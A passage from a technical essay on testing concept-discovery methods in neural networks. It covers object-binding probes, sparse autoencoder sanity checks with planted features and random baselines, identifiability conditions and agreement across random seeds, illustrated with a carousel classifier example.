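P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where a is the size of the part that fades, λ sets how quickly it fades, and c is a floor that remains at any distance. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the average probability of "same object" on one set of photographs fell from 0.69 for the closest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 steps apart. The fit gave a λ of about 5.5 patches and a floor of about 0.43. Singal found the same pattern in CLIP and with three types of probe.

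The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects covering 64 patches or more. At a given distance between patches, the probability of recognising a pair was nearly the same for large and small objects, so the probe does worse on large objects mainly because their patches can be far apart. On a carousel that fills the frame, for example, the probe might group the lights with the nearby roof, and a seat with its pole, but not the lights with the seats.

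Some of the fading may come from the probe, which can learn from ordinary photographs that nearby patches tend to belong to the same object. The floor is also hard to interpret without the corresponding probability for distant patches of different objects. Singal connects the floor to class because the probe wrongly grouped two objects of the same class more often than two of different classes. The gap was 12 to 13 points, roughly twice what simple similarity between activations produced.

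*Objects as Addresses* (2026) compares pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same class. It matches the pairs in distance and direction so that nearness cannot distinguish them. The score is the chance that a random same-object pair ranks above a random different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Nearness alone scored 0.79 on unmatched pairs. On matched pairs, the similarity of ordinary activations scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight vision transformers, while the best comparisons inside attention scored 0.62 to 0.81.

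The signal was strongest in particular attention heads, which are the units that decide how much information each patch takes from every other patch. *Objects as Addresses* averages the positions that a patch takes information from and calls the result its attention address:

μᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the position of patch j and Aᵢⱼ is the share of patch i's attention that goes to it. In one DINOv2 head, these addresses could tell whether two different body parts, such as a head and a torso, belonged to the same person, with a score of 0.935. Identical copies of a zebra had separate addresses, and when one copy moved, its address moved with it.

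This is the best evidence here that a network links parts that look different. The head is in layer 10 of 12, which also qualifies the finding by Li and colleagues that late layers merge identical objects. An attention head may still distinguish the objects after the difference has become hard to find in the layer's activations. But this head was selected for being good at the task, and no head stood out in the transformer trained on ImageNet labels, which is the closest of the eight to an ordinary classifier.

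### What binding is made of

A network can bind patches together without any concept of the object they form. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained quadratic probes on pictures of two identical random blobs, which no network could recognise as familiar objects. They then tested the probes on new blobs and on scrambled versions, with the patches rotated or moved around within the object. The probes were regularly more accurate on intact blobs, so they relied partly on outlines that continue smoothly from one patch to the next. They were still far above chance on scrambled blobs, which suggests that nearness and other cues also matter.

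Tartaglini and Lepori also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that responded more strongly between neighbouring patches when an outline ran through both. Disabling five of these heads often reduced the probes' performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. A network that had never learned what a carousel is could bind a carousel's patches in the same way, by following the edge of the roof and the lines of the poles.

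A second difficulty is that people decide what counts as an object when they label the probe's training data. Singal found that the probe grouped a part with its whole as often as it grouped two patches within the whole. The outline of a mug includes its handle, so the probe probably learned to group them from the labels. This result doesn't show that the network lacks a separate concept of a handle. A carousel horse is a harder case, because one person may outline it as an object and another as part of the carousel. If the activations carry both kinds of information, a probe trained on either set of labels would succeed, but the two probes would give different results for whether the horse belongs to the carousel.

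Probes show only that the information is present. To test whether performance depends on it, Li and colleagues altered the activations in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They took the part of each activation that the probe used for binding and shuffled it among the patches of a picture, then retrained a simple classifier to outline objects from the altered activations. Overlap with the correct answer fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for outlining individual objects and from 44.1% to 39.2% for labelling patches by class. The network's own training error also rose, from 0.618 to 0.675.

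Shuffling any component of similar size might do comparable damage, so the drop alone is moderate evidence. Li and colleagues also did the reverse, adding the correct binding information from the true outlines. Overlap for individual objects rose only to 37.0%, a small gain considering that the classifier received part of the answer. They say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks. These tests also did not measure a class score, so they do not show whether a network needs binding to recognise a carousel.

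### From part concepts to object concepts

Interactions and binding probes do not show whether the concepts in a list combine into a larger concept. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis address this in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* by finding concepts in several layers and measuring the links between them. Their method divides pictures of one class into regions by clustering the network's activations, starting at the last layer and subdividing each region in the layer before. It then passes each region through the network separately and groups the results with K-means, much as ACE does.

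The strength of the link between two concepts is a version of the TCAV score. It is the share of the later concept's regions for which a small step in the earlier concept's direction would bring the later layer's activation closer to the later concept's centre. If a step towards "lights" in a middle layer moved 90% of "carousel" regions closer to the carousel concept in a later layer, the link's strength would be 0.9.

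For the class "tow truck" in VGG-16, concepts for wheels and asphalt in the eighth layer contributed to a concept of a wheel on the road in the ninth. The final layer had one concept for tow trucks and another for the background, including roads, trees and people. For the class "jay" in a different network, several concepts for bird parts in a middle layer contributed to two later concepts, one for blue jays and one for other jays. Across several types of network, the number of concepts peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the network and fell to about two in the last layer, usually one for the object and one for the background.

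This pattern fits a network that moves from parts to wholes, but the method also contributes to it. Kowal and colleagues designed the regions to grow with depth, so late concepts necessarily cover more of the picture. They choose the number of regions with a measure that compares clusters and so needs at least two, which makes a split between object and background likely even in the last layer. ACE has the opposite bias, since its segments stay the same size in every layer. For the same late layer, ACE could return parts of a tow truck while this method returned the whole vehicle.

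Kowal and colleagues checked their concepts by weakening them inside the network. Accuracy fell faster than when they weakened random directions, which supports the claim that the output depends on these concepts. They also found that when a concept had strong chains of links to a class, its regions, shown alone, tended to get a high score for that class. This is weaker support for the links, because regions that look like a tow truck would probably get both strong links and high scores even if the network didn't build "tow truck" out of its parts.

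The links also have the weaknesses of TCAV scores, which don't measure the size of an effect and can make every part look important because of one shared component. Strong links from wheels and from asphalt also don't show that the later concept depends on both, because either might be enough.

The links are still useful for finding possible causes of a mistake. Kowal and colleagues examined a picture of a tricycle that a ResNet-50 had misclassified as a rickshaw. The wheels and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but from the second of the four examined layers onwards, the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts. Replacing the hood in the photograph would be an easy way to test whether it caused the mistake.

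### Which layer the claim is about

A network can have separate concepts for the parts of a carousel in one layer and a single "carousel" concept in a later one. Whether it has part concepts can therefore depend on the layer, so a claim about them has to name the layer.

ACE's carousel list could show at most that lights, poles and seats are separate at "mixed_8". This is not the last layer of Inception-V3, so the network might still combine them later.

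The interaction formula can help locate where the network joins the parts, because v(T) can be the strength of a later concept instead of the class score. An example is a "carousel" concept from the kind of analysis Kowal and colleagues use. Someone could hide the lights, poles and seats in every combination and calculate the triple interaction for that concept at several layers, with the parts in place and then moved. If the interaction was near zero at "mixed_8" but large two layers later, and only with the parts in place, the network would seem to combine the parts between those layers. If it was already large at "mixed_8", ACE's list would leave out a concept that the layer contains, although the layer might also still represent the parts separately.

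## Testing the method on known structure and on random networks

Nobody knows which concepts Inception-V3 contains, so nobody can check whether the carousel list is correct. Researchers can instead run a discovery method on cases where they know the answer, or on random networks, which have learned nothing, and see whether its scores change.

A method's score is evidence of structure only if it falls when the structure is absent. Suppose a method returns a tidy list of parts for 95% of the networks that represent parts separately, and for 90% of the networks that don't. Someone who starts at even odds and sees a tidy list should raise the probability of separate parts only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If the method returned a tidy list for only 5% of the networks without separate parts, the probability would rise to 95%.

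TCAV fails this test, because in the earlier examples every part of the carousel scored 100% whether or not the network had a separate detector for it.

### Features planted in the activations

Structure is easiest to know when the experimenter has created it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. To make each artificial activation, they switched features on or off at random, gave each active feature a random strength and added them up. About 20 features were active at a time. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 3 in every million activations to about 6%, because real networks also seem to have a few common features and many rare ones.

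They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, both matching the true values. TopK keeps the 20 largest weights for every input. BatchTopK keeps the largest weights across a batch of inputs, so one input can have more active latents than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka uses the nested dictionaries described earlier.

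Their first measure, explained variance, is about rebuilding:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version and E is the average over all inputs. The result is 1 for perfect rebuilding and 0 for doing no better than giving the average activation every time. The second measure is about finding the planted features:

recovery of feature f = the highest cosine similarity between f and any latent's direction

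With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature would have a similarity of about 0.35 to it. A similarity above 0.8 is therefore very unlikely to occur by chance.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 had a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%.

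Wrong directions can rebuild activations fairly well because there are so many of them. With a dictionary of 3,200 directions, there are so many ways to combine 20 that some combinations will come close to almost any point in a 100-dimensional space.

TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equal-frequency data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three types failed at a task that was possible. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. That may be right, but the number of planted features varied between activations, typically from about 15 to 25, so BatchTopK's flexible limit should have suited the data better. How well a method does can evidently be hard to predict from its design.

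The SAEs found only 7% to 9% of the features, but these were almost exclusively the most common ones. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity. Rarer features are a bigger problem. Carousels are only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so an SAE trained on all of ImageNet could easily miss a feature for carousel seats. ACE avoids this particular problem because it only uses pictures of one class.

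The planted features were also independent of each other, unlike lights and poles. Korznikov and colleagues therefore ran the same four types on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose features are correlated. The table shows the results with 20 active latents. Average recovery is the mean of the recovery measure over all features.

| Type of SAE | Explained variance | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
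| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Here, the autoencoder types that rebuilt activations better also recovered features better, so explained variance has some value for comparing methods under the same conditions. But it is unreliable as an absolute standard. BatchTopK with 100 active latents explained 89% of the variance, about as much as TopK with 20, but its average recovery was only 0.49.

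SAEs have done better in other planted-feature tests. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, report that ordinary SAEs recovered planted features almost perfectly when they had enough latents and a sparsity penalty in the right range, which nobody knows for a real network.

### Concepts planted in pictures

Artificial activations test only the dictionary-learning step. To test a whole explanation of an image classifier, experimenters have to add concepts to images and train a network on those images.

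In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) made pictures containing up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the class. Their method looks for concept directions that are enough to predict the network's output, and they report that it found the relevant shapes more reliably than every method they compared it with. But the method also favors directions that differ from each other and closely match patches of the picture, which suits a dataset of separate shapes. A test relevant to carousels would also need a class that depends on how the shapes are arranged, to see whether the method would still return a list of shapes.

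In a newer test, *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used whole objects as the planted units. They made 12 datasets of collages, with four objects in each picture, and gave every method exactly as many concepts as there were objects. Standard SAEs and older methods struggled to separate the objects. Their SAE variant, which keeps each concept direction close to a weighted average of real activations, did better.

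Both tests can misjudge a method because a network may not represent the concepts that the experimenter put in the pictures. If a network had learned to detect the parts of an object separately, a method that correctly reported those parts would score lower in the collage test. In the earlier experiment with a ring and a many-sided ball, networks reported the ball whenever they detected the ring, so a method that found only one concept would have been right about the network, even though the experimenter had put two in the pictures.

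Researchers must also choose which direction counts as the right answer. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) distinguishes the encoding direction, which a concept adds to the activation, from the decoding direction, which detects the concept. Suppose lights add to the activation in the direction (0.8, 0.6) and poles in the direction (1, 0). The best direction for detecting lights without responding to poles is (0, 1), which is quite different from the encoding direction for lights. The paper reports that its method recovered planted encoding directions in artificial activations without access to the true concept values.

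Setting a network's weights by hand would remove the doubt about what it represents. For example, researchers could build one network with separate detectors for a carousel's lights, poles and seats, and another with a single detector for carousel pieces, then give both the same pictures. A method that recovers internal structure should return three concepts for the first network and one for the second.

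### Dictionaries with random directions

To test SAEs on real networks, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with ones they had prevented from learning. If both score equally well, the score is not evidence that the normal SAE found anything.

In the frozen-decoder baseline, the latents' directions are random and fixed, but the encoder, which determines when each latent fires, is trained as usual. In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, so training can adjust only the thresholds and directions. The soft-frozen baseline starts with random directions and lets each one move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stays at least 0.8.

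Korznikov and colleagues trained all of these on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them on three scores besides explained variance:

- For interpretability, a language model described a latent from texts that activated it. Another language model then used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated the latent, half of which did.
- For sparse probing, they picked the latent that best matched a known property, such as the sentiment of a review, and measured how accurately it predicted that property.
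- For causal editing, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match normal SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, these figures come from different baselines. The table shows the results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

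| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The probing score in the summary comes from the frozen-decoder baseline, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen one.

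The soft-frozen baseline is also much less random than it sounds. A direction of length one can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point while training freely chooses the direction of a perpendicular component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a layer of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so training could bring a latent to a similarity of about 0.6 to that feature. By chance, even the best of the dictionary's 73,728 latents would reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has almost no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature. This all but rules out a close match, but every latent can still learn a good deal.

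They also tried stricter limits. With a similarity of at least 0.95, which leaves a free component of about 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68. With the directions fixed, it dropped to 0.55. Letting the directions change even slightly therefore seems to help with editing.

That drop is larger than it looks, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 (0 for the intended change and 1 for leaving other facts alone). In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and was exactly at chance for probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Measured from 0.5, the trained SAE in the table gained 0.22 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. This is decent evidence that learned directions matter for editing in that layer of Gemma. In Llama and in a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored so close to 0.5 that the test could hardly distinguish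 them from frozen ones.

The frozen decoder is a poor control for interpretability and probing, because both scores depend on when a latent fires, and its encoder learned that normally. The frozen encoder is a better control. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5, so interpretability does fall when the firing patterns are random. Probing falls less, with the frozen encoder's score of 0.64 keeping more than half of the trained SAE's gain over guessing. This is probably a result of selection, since some of the tens of thousands of random latents will match almost any property fairly well.

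Trained SAEs beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each average comes from only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that trained and frozen SAEs are equally good. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. The results support this criticism most strongly for probing.

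They also compared trained and random SAEs on the vision transformer CLIP by looking at images that activated each latent. Some trained latents in two of the four layers responded to clearer concepts than the random ones did, but in the other two layers many trained latents were ambiguous. The comparison was only visual, so it gives little evidence of how large the difference is for image networks.

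### Networks with random weights

A different control leaves the discovery method alone and removes the network's training. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several altered versions:

- In one, they replaced all weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
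- Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network.
- For a third, they used the original models as they were before any training.
- As a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so that the input no longer contained consistent information.

To score a latent, a language model wrote a description of what activated it. The language model then read texts with some tokens marked and judged whether those tokens activated the latent. The score is the chance that a correctly marked text ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

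For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the control with inconsistent tokens stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. The score fell when the input lost its structure, but in large models it hardly depended on whether the network had been trained.

A defender of SAEs can reply that a random network preserves structure from its input. Suppose an activation x is a mixture of a few features, x = Dz, where D contains their directions and z their strengths. A random layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, which gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the strengths, so the output is still a mixture of the same few features.

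For example, suppose a patch of a carousel picture is represented as (1, 0) if it shows lights, (0, 1) if it shows a pole, and (1, 1) if it shows both. A random layer might turn (1, 0) into (2, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 3). A patch with both then becomes (1, 4), the sum of the two. A discovery method that finds the directions (2, 1) and (−1, 3) has found lights and poles in this network, even though the network is untrained.

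This argument leaves out the nonlinear steps in real networks. Heap and colleagues tested small random networks with such steps and found signs that the networks preserve the structure of their input and may make it sparser. They leave open which effect explains the results for language models.

The reply defends SAEs convincingly, since they may well be describing random networks accurately. But it also makes a good score weaker evidence about a trained network, because the structure could come from the input. In the carousel example, a random classifier might separate lights from poles simply because they look different.

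Some measures did separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on four tokens has 2 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later features were more abstract. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone is weak evidence of abstract features, though, because the control with inconsistent tokens also had high entropy.

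Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier study of chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs from text because useful concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not appear as rare features in the input. If so, concepts for parts of an object may be more likely than holistic concepts to show up in random networks too. A single image patch can show a string of bulbs but not the arrangement of a whole carousel. A concept that responds to that arrangement in a trained network and has no counterpart in a random one would be better evidence of learned structure than a concept for bulbs.

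### Random concepts

A list of concepts can also look good because a network's output is easy to predict from almost any list of the same length. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. To build such a model, researchers measure a trained network's activations along a set of concept directions, then train a new classifier on those measurements alone. If the output is that easy to predict, the new classifier can be accurate even when the concepts don't explain the network.

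Researchers replaced the concepts with random directions. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the original network. Models with meaningful concepts, taken from labelled pictures, a database of general knowledge or a language model, did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions.

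This happens because a few random measurements can preserve all the information in an activation. In the small carousel classifier from the beginning, the activation for a patch with lights was (4, 3), and the first number was the patch's contribution to the carousel score. Suppose two arbitrary concepts measure 2a + b and a − b, where a and b are the activation's two numbers. The lights patch then scores 11 and 1. Adding these scores and dividing by 3 gives 4, exactly the patch's contribution, even though neither concept means anything.

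Real activations have many more dimensions, but they often vary in far fewer ways than those dimensions allow. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the activations lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random concepts are enough to reconstruct them exactly, under some assumptions about the classifier. If the activations lie on a curved surface of m dimensions, the number of random concepts needed grows in proportion to m but only logarithmically with the layer's size.

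The same problem affects the completeness score that Yeh and colleagues use to judge their concepts. The score compares the accuracy achieved from the concepts alone with the original network's accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both. To calculate it, they train a small network to turn concept scores back into activations, so a high score means little until it is compared with the score for an equal number of random directions.

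Schmalwasser and colleagues also used artificial pictures whose true concepts are known, showing coloured, textured shapes similar to those of Nicolson and colleagues. They trained a classifier on the concept scores and also applied a fixed rule, such as "red, striped and square", that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. The table shows some of the results. Guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

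| Source of the concept directions | Similarity to true directions | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the same task | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Very different pictures | 0.47 | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.02 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from an object detector | 0.02 | 85% | 100% | 4% |

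The trained classifier was perfect in every row, so its accuracy could not be used to tell whether the concepts were right, but the fixed rule's results did reveal the bad ones. The object detector's concepts were almost useless even though they were 85% accurate. Their accuracy was probably high because most concepts are absent from most pictures, so a detector that rarely reports a concept is usually right.

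In the row with random errors, the directions had almost no similarity to the true ones but still detected the concepts with 98% accuracy. One possible reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction that the concept adds. In planted-feature tests, low similarity to the planted direction is therefore strong evidence against a method that claims to find that direction, but weaker evidence that the method can't detect the concept.

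### Controls for the carousel list

The same kinds of control would work for ACE. Each should use the same pictures, segments and settings as the original explanation.

| Control | Result that would undermine the list |
|---|---|
| Two hand-built networks, one with separate part detectors and one with a shared detector | ACE returns the same parts for both |
| Inception-V3 with random weights | The groups look as coherent as those from the trained network |
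| Carousel segments shuffled between the groups | The shuffled groups get similar importance scores |
| The same number of random directions | They predict the class about as well as the concepts |

A failed control would show that the list, or the score in question, would have looked much the same even if Inception-V3 had no separate detectors for lights, poles and seats, though the network may still have them.

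It would be best for the random network to keep the mean and variance of each layer's weights, as Heap and colleagues did. ACE could then group the 7,250 carousel segments using the random network's activations. People picked out the odd segment 99% of the time for ACE's original concepts, so repeating the test would show how much of that coherence depends on training. If people scored 97% with the random network, nearly all of the coherence would come from the pictures and the method. The importance scores would not be worth comparing, because a random network's carousel score is meaningless.

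A second version could keep the trained weights in the early layers and randomise only the later ones up to "mixed_8". If the groups stayed the same, the early layers would be enough to explain them, and the list would be weak evidence about what "mixed_8" adds.

Shuffling the segments tests whether the importance scores depend on the particular groups. In the earlier example with two numbers, the directions for lights, poles and seats were (0.9, 0.4), (0.8, −0.6) and (1, 0), and the gradient was (1, 0.2). A shuffled group would mix all three parts, so its direction would be roughly their average, (0.9, −0.07). Its sensitivity would be about 0.89, and its TCAV score would be 100%, the same as for the real groups. If this happened in Inception-V3, the high score for "lights" would show only that the group contained pieces of carousels.

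A comparison with random directions has to use as many directions as there are concepts and train the same kind of classifier on them. Repeating the comparison with different numbers of directions is useful because the result may depend on the number. For example, 5 concepts might predict "carousel" much better than 5 random directions, while 200 concepts do no better than 200 random ones. The comparison should also use several independent sets of random directions, because a single set might happen to be unusually good or bad.

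## Testing whether the same concepts come back

A discovery method may return lights, poles and seats in one run and different concepts in the next, even though the network hasn't changed. K-means starts from randomly chosen centres, an SAE starts from random weights, and both learn from only a sample of the possible pictures. Repeating the run with a new random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) or with new pictures shows how much of the list of concepts depends on the seed or the pictures.

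If two runs disagree, the lists can't both be the network's complete set of concepts. Both could still be partly right, because a network may have more concepts than a dictionary has entries. Disagreement is therefore evidence against treating every entry as a unit of the network, but it doesn't show that the network has no units.

Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Principal component analysis makes no random choices, so it gives the same directions every time it runs on the same activations. For the two carousel patches with activations (4, 1) and (1, 4), it would return what the patches share and how they differ, whether or not the network uses either quantity. ACE always returns pieces of a carousel because it cuts up the pictures. Concepts that come back may reflect the network, the pictures or a bias that the method repeats in every run.

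### When the data cannot determine the concepts

Sometimes no amount of data can settle which concepts are the right ones. Suppose a layer records two independent quantities, z₁ for the brightness of a carousel's lights and z₂ for how ornate its seats are. Both have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by any angle θ gives two new quantities:

u₁ = cos θ · z₁ + sin θ · z₂

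u₂ = −sin θ · z₁ + cos θ · z₂

Each has a variance of cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0, and for Gaussian quantities like these, zero covariance means independence. The new pair therefore has exactly the same distribution as the old one. The cloud of activations is round, so rotating it doesn't change its shape. At 45°, the concepts would be "bright and ornate" and "more ornate than bright", which would fit the data just as well as brightness and ornateness.

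The ambiguity disappears if each quantity is instead either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The activations then lie at the four corners of a square. Rotating the square by 45° moves the corners to (√2, 0), (0, √2), (−√2, 0) and (0, −√2), so whenever one new quantity is nonzero, the other is zero. The new quantities are therefore dependent, and a method that looks for independent concepts can reject them.

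### Conditions that make concepts identifiable

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, argue that a discovery method should at least recover known concepts when its assumptions hold. They call concepts identifiable if the method is guaranteed to return them, apart from their order and scale. They prove this under four sets of conditions:

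| Method | Condition on the concepts | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, with different variances | The network encodes them in perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis | Independent, with at most one Gaussian | None on the angles between directions |
| Disjoint mechanisms | May depend on each other | Small changes in different concepts affect different pixels |
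| Independent mechanisms | May depend on each other | Small changes in different concepts affect the picture in perpendicular ways, with relative sizes that vary between pictures |

All four also require the activation to be a linear mixture of the concepts and to have as many dimensions as there are concepts. The last two require the network to be unaffected by any change to the picture that the concepts couldn't have caused.

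The method based on disjoint mechanisms looks at which pixels affect each candidate concept. Suppose one number in an activation is lights plus poles and another is lights minus poles. Pixels showing lights and pixels showing poles each affect both numbers. The sum of the two numbers is twice the lights, so only pixels showing lights affect it. The method searches for combinations like this one, so it doesn't need lights and poles to vary independently.

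Requiring perpendicular effects is looser because it allows two concepts to change the same pixels, but it can leave the axes undetermined again. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky divided into "left sky" and "right sky". If both halves always affect the picture equally strongly, "upper sky" and "lower sky" would also meet the requirement, so the relative sizes of the effects have to vary between pictures.

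Leemann and colleagues confirmed the theory on two artificial datasets. In one, three bars changed colour and a fourth moved, each affecting its own pixels. The method based on disjoint mechanisms recovered the concepts perfectly, while the one based on independent mechanisms failed because the effects were equal in size. In the other, a single bar changed colour, width and position, and the results were reversed.

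On more realistic pictures, recovery was only partial. The pictures showed geometric objects with six varying properties, and a score of 1 meant that the discovered concepts matched the properties one to one. Leemann and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with three pairs of correlated properties. In 11 of the 12 combinations, one of their two methods scored higher than principal component analysis, independent component analysis and the autoencoder's own axes. The largest improvement was from 0.50 to 0.64.

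The test closest to the carousel used a classifier with a six-number activation. When the properties were uncorrelated, independent component analysis scored 0.65 and the disjoint method 0.37. When floor colour and background colour were moderately correlated, the disjoint method scored higher than independent component analysis, 0.39 to 0.31, but was still far from recovering the concepts. A perfect score may have been impossible, because networks can encode properties nonlinearly and this classifier had little need to keep properties that didn't affect the class.

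### Whether the parts of an object meet the conditions

The parts of a carousel aren't independent, because they appear together and all look larger as the camera gets closer. The guarantees for independent component analysis and principal component analysis therefore don't apply.

The disjoint mechanisms condition fits better, since repainting a seat changes different pixels from replacing a bulb. The fit isn't exact, because a pole can hide part of a seat and the lights can tint everything below them. More importantly, the condition excludes most holistic concepts. A concept of the whole carousel depends on the same pixels as the lights, poles and seats, so a network with both kinds of concept would violate the condition. The method would still look for concepts with separate regions in that network, and might return the parts. The theorem shows that the method can find parts if the network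 encodes separate parts, but the carousel list is supposed to establish that the network does encode them.

Strong co-occurrence causes another problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always appear together in the activations, training an SAE to reconstruct those activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. Leemann and colleagues found a similar limit for their own methods. On Gaussian data, these methods kept their advantage over the autoencoder's own axes up to a correlation of about 0.85 and then lost it. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder may have merged the two properties, which would leave nothing to separate.

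Sparsity may also guarantee that the same concepts come back, without requiring independence. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a theorem about dictionaries in which at most k concepts are active at once and no activation has two different descriptions with k or fewer active concepts. If two such dictionaries reconstruct suitable data exactly, they must contain the same concepts, up to order and scale.

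The small classifier from the beginning violates this requirement. Its activations were (4, 3) for lights, (3, 0) for a pole and (2, 2) for a seat. If each patch contains only one concept, (4, 3) can only be lights, but if a patch can contain two, it could also be a third of a pole plus one and a half seats, because (1, 0) + (3, 3) = (4, 3).

The data also have to contain enough different combinations of concepts, which pictures of carousels may not provide. For 16 concepts with three active at once, the theorem calls for 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples, where 560 is the number of ways to choose three concepts. SAEs have thousands of latents, often with dozens active at once, so they would need far more examples than anyone could collect to meet the theorem's conditions. An SAE could still find the right concepts with less data, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

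### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

To compare two dictionaries, researchers must first pair up their latents, because each run lists them in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it twice, once on the directions the decoder adds and once on the encoder's weights, which determine when a latent fires. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7, and called the rest orphans.

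Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M with the same text in the same order, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Adding more runs slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart in another run. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. The trend suggested that some latents would remain unmatched no matter how many runs were added. Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active latents reduced the overlap between SAEs, while longer training increased it.

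Some orphans had clear meanings, although on average they were harder to describe than shared latents. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words, and the two latents had a similarity of 0.10. A user who trained only the other SAE might never have learned that the network carried information about these abbreviations.

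This fits both the view that each run finds a different selection from a larger set and the view that there are many equally good ways to divide up the activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Their results rule out treating a whole dictionary as such a list, but the latents that come back in every run could still be real units.

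### Whether disagreement is avoidable

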